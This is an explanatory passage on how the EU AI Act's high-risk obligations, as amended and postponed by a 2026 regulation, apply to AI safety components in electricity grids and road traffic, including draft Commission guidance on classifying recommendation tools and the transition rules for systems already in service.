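The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training and test data, and document the design and the reasons for it. The system must keep logs, be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and allow people to oversee and stop it. The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor its performance. An action list based on undocumented experience would be hard to defend under these rules.

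These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Railways and aviation can fall under these product rules, and each sector's own laws will provide much of the detail. For aviation, the regulation requires future rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements into account.

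The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that splits substations by itself to prevent blackouts would probably qualify.

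Recommendation tools are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. But it excludes a system that warns the control room of a coming outage, because the warning is only one of several precautions and the system does not act by itself. A program that recommends bus splits could resemble either example, depending on how much the operators rely on it. The road traffic examples are clearer, since they count a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk.

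McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, adds that the rules for critical infrastructure apply only if the user is an organisation its government has designated as critical. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Systems in service before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a new action list or a retrained network would count as a significant change. If so, some operators would have a reason to delay updating an agent's rules after the grid changes.
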